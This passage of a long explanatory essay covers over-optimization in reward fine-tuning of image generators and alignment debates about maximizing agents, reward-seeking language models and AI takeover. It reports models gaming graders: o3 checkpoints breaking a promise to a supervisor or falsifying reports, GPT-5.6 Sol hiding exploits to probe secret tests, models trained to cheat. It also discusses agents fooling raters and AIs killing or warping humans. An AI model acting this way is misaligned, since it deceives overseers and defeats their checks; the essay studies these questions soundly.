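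The opposite order, KL(model‖target), is a doubtful explanation for the loss of variety in earlier methods, though Lee and colleagues partly blame it. DDPO and DRaFT have no KL term in their basic form, and their objective still favors collapse. The two orders also have the same optimum if the model can match the target exactly.

SQDF, by Kang and colleagues from the same research group, also uses the opposite order and keeps much of its variety. It takes a noisy picture x_t, denoises it by one step, and estimates how good the result is likely to be. The exact quantity is the soft Q-function,

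Q(x_t, x_{t−1}) = (1/β) log [ average of exp(βr(x_0)) ]

where the average is over the finished pictures x_0 that the original model could still make from x_{t−1}. SQDF replaces it with the score of a single predicted clean picture. A consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy picture to a clean one, makes the prediction. The gradient then passes through only one denoising step, and a KL penalty applies at every step.

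In the comparison with the two methods that failed, SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14. Across penalty strengths, it also mostly beat DDPO and DRaFT with KL penalties added. A good estimate of the final score seems to matter as much as the penalty.

DAS, which Lee and colleagues include for comparison, uses search without training. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs a search for each picture, which takes extra computation. It matched DRaFT's aesthetic score of 7.22 while keeping all of the original variety (0.65), and its ImageReward was 1.07.

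### Relative rewards

Shen and colleagues changed the score instead. Models such as HPSv2 compare a picture's vector with the vector of a text, so adding words to the text changes what they favour. SRPO, their method, scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted quality, and uses the difference:

r(x) = v(x) · (c₁ − c₂)

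Here c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of the two texts. If the reward model gives reddish pictures a bonus regardless of the text, the bonus appears in both terms and cancels.

SRPO also trains on early denoising steps. It adds stored noise to a finished picture and has the generator remove only a small part. It then uses the stored noise to remove the rest exactly, so it can score a clear picture even at high noise levels. It gives late steps less weight because annotators found far more oversaturated or overly smooth pictures when the team trained on late steps alone.

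SRPO raised the share of FLUX.1 [dev] pictures rated excellent overall from 5.3% to 29.4%, and the share rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%. The ordinary HPSv2 score stayed at 0.289. Part of SRPO's lead over the other methods probably comes from its instructions, since it trained specifically for realism and they did not. It also depends on the reward model having learned the added words. For example, "Cyberpunk", which is rare in the HPSv2 data, produced grid-like flaws.

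### Training on fewer steps

*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds AdaScope to existing reinforcement learning methods so that they skip training at both ends of the denoising process. Within that process, training starts once the picture's match with the prompt changes steadily from step to step, and ends when the score stops improving. On average, it covers roughly steps 5 to 32.

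DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7 in 5.2 hours with AdaScope and 12.3 hours without it. At that score, AdaScope raised variety from 0.58 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.03. Variety also improved for the three other methods tested, including DPOK, but ImageReward fell for one of them, from 0.89 to 0.76.

SQDF and SRPO differ on which denoising steps cause the damage. SQDF gives less weight to early steps, and without this its images became less varied and matched their prompts less well. SRPO gives less weight to late steps. These results are compatible if early steps are harmful mainly when the method can't yet predict the finished image, a problem SRPO avoids by using known noise.

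Comparing results across papers is harder. Yan and colleagues measured an ImageReward of 0.97 for plain DDPO at an aesthetic score of 7, while Lee and colleagues measured 0.27 at 6.83. Both used the same base model and similar prompts. This gap is about as large as DAV's improvement over DDPO.

### Better reward models

Ba and colleagues argue that the scores themselves penalize detail. They approximate CLIP's similarity between a picture v and a text t as

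I(v;t) / √( I(t) × I(v) )

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in each and I(v;t) is the amount they share. Once a picture shows everything in the prompt, the formula becomes √(I(t)/I(v)), so a picture with four times as much information gets half the score. This is a rough model of CLIP, but it fits what happened when they used CLIP similarity to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The aesthetic score crashed from 6.29 to 5.18, and the files became smaller.

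Their replacement has two parts. The first measures how much of the prompt the picture contains, and its training targets stop rising once the match is good enough. The second scores the picture without using the text. Fine-tuning on the second part raised the aesthetic score slightly, to 6.45, and produced more detailed pictures.

Their accuracy figures are less convincing. Both parts were right 100% of the time on pairs in which one picture came from a newer generator with a more elaborate prompt. The team counted those pictures as better because of how it made them, not because people chose them, so a model could get a perfect result by recognizing the generator. On pairs where people did choose, both parts were right about 65% of the time, well below PickScore's 74.8%.

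### Prevented or postponed

Early stopping postpones collapse by definition. Training on fewer steps probably does too, because it changes how the generator reaches a high score but not which generator would have the highest average score. A better reward model makes the flaws harder to reach, but some picture will still have the highest score. SRPO removes biases that don't depend on the text, but the difference of two scores that it uses is also a score that training can push too far. Shen and colleagues saw no over-optimization, but their run took only ten minutes on 32 graphics cards.

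DAV without a penalty also belongs here, despite its good results. Each search favours pictures that score highly relative to the current generator, which earlier rounds have already tilted. If every round tilted the distribution by exp(βr) and the generator matched it perfectly, k rounds would tilt the original by exp(kβr). As k grew, the distribution would again concentrate on the highest-scoring picture.

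A KL penalty towards the original generator, as in DPOK, SQDF and the penalized version of DAV, prevents complete collapse if it is strong enough and training finds the optimum. The pictures can still be bad if degenerate ones dominate the tilted distribution, since the generator will then mostly produce those. DAS and best-of-n avoid cumulative drift because they start every picture from the same unchanged generator.

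## Whether a goal-directed AI would sample or maximize

Grace used faces to answer an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made in 2009. Yudkowsky held that human value is fragile. If an AI's goals lacked just one component, such as boredom, its ideal future might be a single wonderful moment repeated forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet generators trained on photographs practically never leave out the nose. (She did once see a face made of neon green goo.)

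She suggested that an adult who writes down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose. The errors of a system that learns from many examples are more likely to be small, and she could not think of a slight difference in values that would obviously be disastrous.

Soares replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he accepted that AIs can work out what a face is, but said the most face-like thing they could produce would not look very human. He also questioned whether anyone could aim an AI at a human concept, among other objections.

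### Producing faces and choosing outcomes

One commenter on Grace's essay objected that Soares's test has little to do with how people use these models. People sample from a generator rather than search for the most face-like picture.

A defender of Soares accepted this description and thought it supported his argument. The defender argued that people want an AI to learn their values so that it can choose between outcomes. A face generator turns random numbers into pictures and only has to get its usual pictures right. A value function scores possible outcomes, and an agent searches for those with high scores, so the function has to be right about any outcome the search finds. Similarly, someone who wants to write an excellent essay has to recognise excellence reliably, and being able to write typical essays doesn't help much.

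The experiments on classifiers support the defender. A network can sort photographs almost perfectly and still give its highest scores to images of static, so a generator's good pictures are weak evidence about whether a learned score would stay accurate in a search for the inputs that score highest. The experiments don't show whether a capable AI would search in that way.

Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had argued about nearly the same thing years earlier. Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more capable machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with those values would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, because such a machine would recognise human expressions better than people do. Yudkowsky replied that a machine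 can know what its designers meant and have no reason to care about it.

Commenters on Grace's essay disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. Some took him to doubt that an AI could learn human values from examples while people could still correct it, a worry that the success of machine learning has weakened. Others said the problem had always been getting the AI to care. His writing from 2008 gives the first group some support, since he described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully settle. The faces are evidence about learning such a category, while Soares's remark concerns what an agent would do with a learned category after adopting it as a goal.

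### Does having a goal require maximizing?

In the same essay, Grace questioned whether advanced AI systems would maximize. A perfect maximizer always takes the action with the best expected result according to one fixed evaluation. No physical system can do this, because the calculation is too large. Real systems fall on a range between a thermostat and this ideal, with people somewhere in the middle. A robot could tidy a house using many simple reflexes without ever looking for new and strange ways to make it tidier.

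She also doubted that buyers would want the far end of this range. People want an AI to take over planning, which favours systems with goals. But if maximizers tend to cause destructive side effects, buyers have a reason to prefer something milder. Some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers, so the market would still produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society.

A standard counterargument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them more consistent. Grace replied that attempts to do this can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is confused about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle. She guessed that such attempts fail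 less often than they succeed.

All this gives good reason not to assume that every capable AI will be close to a perfect maximizer. It is less reassuring about classifiers and reward models, because a search can go wrong long before it finds the true maximum. A few hundred steps of gradient ascent are enough to fool an ordinary image classifier. An imperfect maximizer can therefore still search hard enough to make a particular score unreliable.

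### Planning by guided diffusion

Another commenter proposed that an AI could plan the way guided diffusion models make pictures. One network would learn which sequences of events are realistic, and a second would score outcomes and steer the sampling towards good ones. More computation should make such a planner's plans more realistic rather than stranger.

Michael Janner and colleagues had published such a planner, Diffuser, a few months before the commenter wondered whether anyone had tried one. Diffuser treats a whole sequence of states and actions like a picture and removes noise from all the time steps together. A second network predicts the total reward of the partly noisy sequence, and its gradient shifts each denoising step, just as a classifier's gradient does in image guidance. The system then carries out the first action and plans again. It worked in mazes and with simulated robots,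 where its training data contained plenty of relevant examples, so these tests provide little evidence about plans unlike anything in the data.

On this view, Soares had picked the wrong image. A failure by this kind of planner would be like producing a highly realistic picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. The generator is good enough to make a workable plan, but the judge is too weak to detect that the plan is harmful. This seems a better description of how guided planning would go wrong, but it is not very reassuring, because a realistic plan will work, while an unrealistic one will usually just fail.

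The commenter proposed improving the judge along with the generator, and testing both in simulations before using them. Good image classifiers existed years before good image generators, which might mean that recognising bad plans is easier than producing capable ones. But those early classifiers sorted ordinary photographs well and were very easy to fool, so the comparison supports this idea only if the judge is given ordinary plans.

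### Typical plans and unusual goals

Soares's defender agreed that staying close to the generator's distribution keeps faces realistic, but objected that it gives up quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. But most good futures would probably seem strange to people today, and an AI kept close to typical outcomes could not bring them about. It might not even be able to use unusual methods. If it can't predict outcomes perfectly, the developers would in practice be keeping it close to familiar plans, so it could do little that people had not done before.

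Quantilizers face this trade-off. If a useful plan needs ten independent decisions, and the typical planner makes each one once in 100 times, the whole plan comes up once in 10^20 attempts. A limit loose enough to make that plan likely gives little protection.

The advocate of guided planning replied that the planner could retrain on its own plans and so gradually learn to do new things. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, did something like this. It started with random moves and reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by training on games it played against itself.

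Retraining solves the problem of novelty but, like repeated rounds of best-of-n, it shifts the distribution that was supposed to keep the planner safe. This shift was not a problem for AlphaZero because the rules of the game determine who won. When the judge is learned, each round can also reinforce plans that the judge wrongly rates highly.

### A generator that has never seen a face

The same defender made a testable prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those containing faces, then guided towards faces with a classifier. The defender expected that getting good faces this way would be very difficult or impossible, and that the results would be weird and nightmarish.

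In the one-dimensional example, faces follow N(2,1) and non-faces N(−2,1), and the generator has learned only the non-faces. Multiplying its density by the odds of "face", exp(4x), gives N(2,1), which is exactly the distribution of faces. So with a perfect classifier, a generator that was never trained on a face can still produce perfect ones.

Ordinary guidance, however, uses the probability of "face" rather than the odds, and the probability levels off as it nears 1. Weighting the non-face distribution by p(face|x) gives a distribution centred at 0, halfway between the two classes. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 10 moves the peak only to about 0.66. In both cases, the typical sample only just passes for a face.

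A classifier causes more trouble if it leaves out one of the features that distinguish faces. For example, each picture might have a second number, u, that also follows N(2,1) for faces and N(−2,1) for everything else. A classifier that uses only x is right 97.7% of the time, so training may do little to make it use u. Multiplying the non-face distribution by exp(4x) then moves the mean of x to 2 but leaves the mean of u at −2, so the resulting pictures typically have one feature of a face without the other.

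A generator trained on both classes would avoid this mistake, because nearly everything in its training data with x near 2 also has u near 2. If it samples in proportion to p(face|x), about 97% of its pictures are proper faces, even though the classifier doesn't use u. The generator supplies the information about u, which it can learn only from training data that includes faces.

Existing image generators provide some indirect evidence. Disco Diffusion, for example, has trouble with people, who have few categories of their own in ImageNet. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on pictures filtered for adult content. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company acknowledged the next month that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Version 2.1 used a weaker filter. However, 2.0 also used a different text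 encoder than earlier versions, and both Disco Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.0 were trained on plenty of faces.

Generators can draw things that weren't in their training pictures if those things combine familiar features. In 2023 Maya Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on simple coloured shapes, holding back some combinations of shape, colour and size. The models learned to draw the missing combinations anyway, though those further from the training examples took longer to appear. In 2021 Rinon Gal and colleagues used CLIP to change the weights of a GAN that made pictures of dogs, so that it made pictures of other animals without training on pictures of them. Dogs and other animals share fur, eyes and a general layout, so the GAN could reuse most of what it had learned.

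The prediction therefore looks plausible for a model that has never seen anything like a face, but doubtful for one that has seen plenty of monkeys and dolls. The corresponding question for planning is whether good but unfamiliar futures are made of familiar parts.

### Rare failures, and failures that look like successes

Some critics thought Grace's comparison failed even if the AI only ever samples. One of them, in a recorded conversation about the essay, pointed out that if a face generator fails once in a quadrillion draws, nobody is hurt and the developers can fix the fault when they see it. An AI in charge of something important might do irreparable damage the first time it fails, however low its average error rate.

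The other speaker, who liked Grace's essay, said that one serious mistake in a million would be wonderful news for someone who had expected most superintelligent systems to aim for a worthless future. The critic objected that many AIs would make many decisions. If they made ten million important decisions a day, that rate would mean ten serious mistakes a day. Both have a point, because Grace was arguing against near-certain catastrophe, and a system that usually does well but occasionally fails badly is a different and more hopeful problem, though still a dangerous one.

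The two also agreed that a person can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but nobody can judge a complicated plan that reliably. In a standard thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond and people check on it through a camera. Training the AI on their approval rewards it equally for protecting the diamond and for showing the camera a convincing picture of one. This problem doesn't arise with faces, because the goal is only a picture that looks like a face to everyone.

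Soares's defender made a similar point by imagining an army of perfect human labellers. Even if they replaced the learned classifier, the AI could still get high ratings by making things look good, so someone who asks for a very difficult task must ensure that deceiving the labellers is at least as difficult as doing the task. Sampling reduces this problem only to the extent that deceptive plans are rare in the distribution, and a distribution learned from what people do would presumably include some.

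A related problem arises when a score is perfectly accurate but incomplete. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, was trained only to win, regardless of the margin. When it was far ahead, it often played moves that looked pointless, since these still won. People who wanted to learn good moves from it found this unhelpful.

### Agents that search for highly rated plans

Late in 2022, some alignment researchers extended the case against maximizing. They argued that developers should not build an AI that searches for highly rated plans, however good the rating system is, because such an AI is searching for the rating system's mistakes.

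The main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could raise him to care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or to care about hard work and good behaviour themselves. He would act the same either way while he is young. Later, the son who cares about ratings discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates his day more highly when he spends time near the gym, so he starts spending time there. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument or string of symbols that made her give any plan the top rating. The son who cares about hard work and good behaviour themselves would have no reason to look for one.

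The effect behind this is called the optimizer's curse. When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is on average too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates follow N(0,1). The chosen option's value is then overestimated by 0.85 on average with three options, by 2.5 with 100 and by about 7 with a trillion. The overestimate therefore grows slowly when errors are normally distributed, and in this example the chosen option is no worse than the rest. The danger comes from a few options with enormous errors, like the degenerate input that dominated the tilted distribution, and a large enough space of plans almost certainly contains some.

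The argument does not depend on human values being complicated. An AI that searches for the plan that a rating system scores highest for diamonds would have the same incentive to fool the system as one that searches for the plan scored highest for justice. Its proponents also doubted that the raters could keep up by improving along with the planner, because a planner that knows how the raters work can design plans to fool them.

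The case against rating-seekers is strong, but the second boy may not be as safe as he looks. He also has to estimate which plan involves the most hard work, and his estimates contain errors. If he compared a trillion plans and took the one with the highest estimate, he would suffer from the optimizer's curse too. He is protected because he thinks of a few sensible plans and picks a good one. He isn't looking for errors, and he considers too few plans to run into the worst errors by accident. So the argument supports two separate pieces of advice, one about what an AI should care about and one about how widely it should search.

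### What language models do now

Most current AI agents are language models that can use tools. They are samplers in the sense that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from the model's probabilities. But reinforcement learning has shifted the distribution they sample from towards outputs that earned a high reward in training, much as aesthetic fine-tuning does with image generators.

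A model that samples its words at random can still maximize through the reasoning it writes. For example, it could list 100 plans, predict how a grader would rate each and pick the best. Training determines how common such reasoning becomes.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning can strengthen traits that the reward does not explicitly target. It uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The tilted distribution obeys a simple relation of the same kind. If t is any trait of an output and r is its reward, then

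d/dβ (average of t) = covariance of r and t

with both the average and the covariance taken under the current distribution. A trait becomes more common whenever it tends to accompany high reward, whether or not it causes the reward.

For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its answers. These answers earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.6. If each round of training scales how common each answer is in proportion to its reward, their share rises from 10% to 12.9% after one round. Each round multiplies the odds of such an answer by 4/3, so their share passes 50% after eight rounds, even if nobody meant to reward thinking about the grader.

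Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether something like this happens in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a helpful model and a reward-seeking one act the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, since the model may recognise the test. In one case GPT-5.5 did so and submitted the code that the user preferred.

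They therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Each set of documents gave the grader one preference and some other authority the opposite one. A second copy of the model was trained on the same documents with the preferences swapped. If the documents had described only the grader, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might have concluded that users like it too, and adopted the style to please them.

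Write R₁ for how often a model uses a feature, such as double quotation marks, when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ for how often it does so when the beliefs are reversed. The measure is

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

where the logit is again the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the right authority. The version trained to please users was the exception, siding slightly with the grader on three of the four tests.

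They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during training against each of the three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The trend towards the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

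Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

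In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 9% is the more striking figure, because the late checkpoint had broken its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though it also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The model showed a similar pattern in a second test, in which it could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

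These checkpoints resemble the boy who cares about ratings more than the one who cares about his work. But the experiment measures what a model's behaviour depends on, not how widely the model searches. Using double quotation marks because a grader rewards them requires no search. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, give better evidence of search. In these tests, described by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests.

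The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too limited or too narrow, or the method may work less well on that model. Højmark and colleagues also found very different effects across models when they compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

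Variety in the training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, reward-seeking can prevail if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first.

Suppose, as a simplification, that thinking about the grader helps in every type of task, that each task-specific habit helps in only one, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of whatever helps in that round by 4/3. Each habit starts out 10,000 times as common as thinking about the grader. After 100 rounds on one type of task, that task's habit is still 10,000 times as common. But if the 100 rounds are split equally between two types, each habit grows for 50 rounds and thinking about the grader grows for all 100, which makes it about 175 times as common as either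 habit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, and checks it on several models and training set-ups. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that hypothesis is right, developers who broaden training to make their agents more capable could also make them more reward-seeking, even though the agents still sample every word at random.

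## What a weak preference about humans would select

An AI that picks up many goals in training might also pick up a slight preference about people. If that AI then became powerful enough to rearrange the solar system, even a very slight preference could matter a lot, because a billionth of the sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The dispute is over what the AI would do with that billionth, and whether the result would contain any real people.

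### A small budget, spent on the favourite

Write the value that the AI places on an outcome as

M + εV

where M is how well the outcome serves the AI's main goals, V is how well it satisfies the preference about people, and ε is a billionth. Between two outcomes with the same M, the AI takes the one with the higher V, however small ε is. Multiplying a score by a billionth doesn't move its maximum. The weakness of the preference limits what the AI will pay, but it doesn't keep the AI's choice close to ordinary people.

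A weak preference changes a sampler's output only slightly. In the one-dimensional example, where faces follow N(2,1), tilting the distribution by exp(0.01x) gives N(2.01,1). Maximizing 0.01x, by contrast, sends x as far as maximizing x does.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which remain because some people enjoy having them around. An AI might enjoy having people around too, but this would save them only if it liked them better than the "plethora of puppets" it could build from their atoms. This is the same worry as in his remark about the most face-like image. In the comments, he accepts that an AI is moderately likely to have a tiny interest in something like humans, but he doesn't count an optimized facsimile of humanity as humanity surviving.

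*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* applies this to current chatbots. A model trained to play a warm character might, with enough power, create a great many digital conversation partners to be warm to. That world would include today's people only if the model cared about them specifically.

### How the AI's other goals would change the result

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient solution to any other problem. An AI with a drive resembling curiosity, for instance, could satisfy it without people. The supplement therefore distinguishes an AI that has some human values from one that has all of them at a low weight, since only the second would set aside a small, pleasant future for humanity.

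The supplement also argues that preferences interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

The formula shows when the AI would make such edits. Suppose flourishing people would add one billionth to the total. An edit that spoils a fifth of this lowers the total by 0.2 billionths, so the AI makes it if its other goals gain more than that. A weaker preference lowers this threshold.

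But they may have almost nothing to gain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guesses in the comments on Soares's essay that killing everyone would get an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Changing people's characters would presumably do even less for a goal such as making computer chips. An AI would be much more likely to edit people if its other preferences also concerned them, such as how they talk or what they approve of. An AI that absorbed millions of small preferences from human writing would probably have many like these.

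### Cows and cow-shaped objects

Christiano's main reply is that a preference about people can be a concern for what they want, rather than a taste for things that resemble them. People, for example, care a little about what actual cows want, and try not to do things to them that the cows would hate if they understood. He calls this "kindness", meaning giving some weight to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. If people only liked the look of cows, they would do better to replace cows with highly optimized cow-shaped objects.

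The two kinds of preference have different formulas:

- Resemblance: V = Σ s(x), summed over everything x in the world, where s is a score for being human-like.
- Reference to individuals: V = Σ u_i(outcome), summed over the people i alive today, where u_i is how well the outcome suits person i.

Under the first formula, the AI does best by filling its budget with whatever scores highest per kilogram. Under the second, a puppet adds nothing because it isn't on the list, and killing someone to make room for one lowers the total if that person wanted to live.

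All the classifiers in the image experiments score resemblance. Even a system that recognises one particular person usually does so by appearance. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that made a face-recognition network mistake one wearer for the actress Milla Jovovich. If an AI identified people this way, even a preference about particular people would become a preference for whatever resembled them. A farmer who knows where a cow has been can tell her from a statue, because the statue doesn't share her history. Image experiments can therefore show how scores for resemblance fail, but they provide no evidence about how often a trained AI ends up with a preference that refers to particular individuals instead.

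Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reference to humanity would be a better target. They write in a footnote in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement that developers need not list every human value if they can point an AI at humanity and at what humans are trying to do. They consider this possible in principle but far beyond current training methods.

### How likely is kindness?

Christiano thinks a little kindness could arise without anyone aiming for it. Humans, the only example of an intelligent species, spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures. Tiny amounts of kindness also take so few resources that training would hardly select against them.

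He adds that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances to be kind. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was kind. But if they all came from the same source, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

An obvious objection is that people single out kindness because they happen to have it, and any species might expect others to share its quirks. Christiano replies that this would be a fair objection to expecting AIs to like art, since people only ask about art because they like it, but that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the species isn't kind itself.

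He also discusses Yudkowsky's view that human kindness came from many accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. If ten separate accidents each made people a bit kinder, other minds would probably have some helpful accidents of their own. AIs, for example, learn by imitating people and by pleasing them. He finds only one opposing argument compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. Long training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

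*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* doubts that imitation leads to real concern. It compares a chatbot to an actor who imitates a grieving man so well that no observer can tell them apart. When a doctor offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000, the man pays at once, but the actor sees no reason to. A commenter replied that a language model that has only been pretrained has no actor with its own life and goals behind the role. That is a good objection to the analogy, but later training on coding and other long tasks could still give the model other goals.

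One species is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but it makes a probability near zero hard to defend. Christiano claims little more than that. He also thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, largely because AIs might fight each other or kill people while seizing power.

### What would suit a person?

Soares, who renamed Christiano's kindness "pseudokindness", answered that the second formula leaves the hard part undefined, because u_i could mean what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection. The choice could determine whether an AI that tries to satisfy a baby's preferences lets the baby grow up.

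The supplement gives examples of what could go wrong, which it offers as illustrations and not as predictions:

| What the AI does | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a budget | Someone wishes for the end of humanity |
| Grants wishes but keeps people apart | Most people ruin their own minds or lives |
| Holds people to the values of the 2020s | Nobody can outgrow them |
| Lets values change, with some steering | People become what the AI prefers |
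| Counts almost every animal as a person | A paradise for nematodes |
| Runs people's minds on a computer and leaves them alone | The first to master the system rules it permanently |

Anyone who writes down u_i faces the dilemma shown in the third and fourth rows. If the formula uses people's present preferences, those preferences can't develop. If it uses their later preferences, the AI can raise V by making those later preferences easier to satisfy.

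Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could give them what they want in a way that also led them to learn the meaning of friendship. Similarly, something slightly better could take the whole budget that an AI might otherwise spend on people. So the cow argument doesn't fully avoid the problem, because an AI that maximizes V will look for the version of helping that is best by its own standards.

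Christiano replied that most people who want to help a creature would consult it, and would try something else if it hated the proposed help. Helping someone in a way that is as bad as murder seems to him an unusual mistake. Some utilitarians might make it, but ordinary respect for autonomy prevents it. Another commenter added that a helper who is afraid of doing harm can leave the creatures alone.

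Soares imagined a slower failure, in which the creatures agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. A teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it permanently if someone gave them the power to.

Consulting people rules out the puppets, since almost everyone would refuse to be replaced by one. It works less well against a long series of small changes, unless the AI also asks whether people want the end result. The AI must also consult the actual people rather than imitations of them. In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal so that human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky predicted in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the machine would then imitate agreement too, by mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying yes.

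### Kept but warped

Soares had expected most kinds of slight caring to end with everyone dead, though he wasn't sure his confidence was above 90%. After the exchange, he found it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. Random drives might often produce preferences about existing creatures, and he thought this argument supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. He did not give a final estimate.

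This is a real concession about whether people would survive, but it concedes little about how they would fare. The equivalent for images is to start the search from a photograph instead of static. With a robust classifier, the result is recognizable, but the search still moves the picture towards whatever the classifier scores highly.

One commenter went further, accepting that an AI might prefer humans optimized to an extreme along various dimensions, but betting that they would still be "basically people" in the ways that matter. That bet depends on whether the AI's preference is for the things that matter, or at least can't be satisfied without them. In the two-number example, the search didn't change v because the score didn't depend on it. If v stands for having experiences, and the AI's preference is only for good conversation, the bet is that good conversation requires experiences.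 Chatbots already hold good conversations, and people disagree about whether chatbots have experiences.

Pictures can't settle this, because a portrait can be perfect without a real person behind it. Even if the commenter is right, creating new optimized people would not help the people whose atoms the AI used.

### Refusing an action and choosing a world

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. He argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such refusals can tolerate more error.

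A person who won't lie checks whether each action involves lying, and doesn't need a plan to minimize the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith compares this judgement to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which image classifiers do well enough to be useful even though adversarial examples can fool them. Creating the most cat-like image possible would require a much more accurate concept of a cat.

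He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some strange cases. Two honest people also disagree about such cases and can still trust each other in most others. If the AI tried to take the most schmonest action possible, it might do something odd, but it usually wouldn't need to take over the world. A long-term goal, by contrast, gives an AI a reason to seek power whether the goal is slightly wrong or exactly right.

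Carlsmith's argument is mainly about whether an AI takes control. It is of little help to people already living under an AI that has taken control and has a slight taste for human-like things. But those people could also be protected if the AI refused to kill people or alter them without their consent, even if its favourite world contained no humans.

The comparison with classifiers is fair, but it slightly overstates how well they generalize. Their accuracy on new photographs depends on how those photographs differ from the training set, as the results on ImageNet-A and Waterbirds showed. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI capable of destroying the world would need to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

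### A threshold and whatever gets past it

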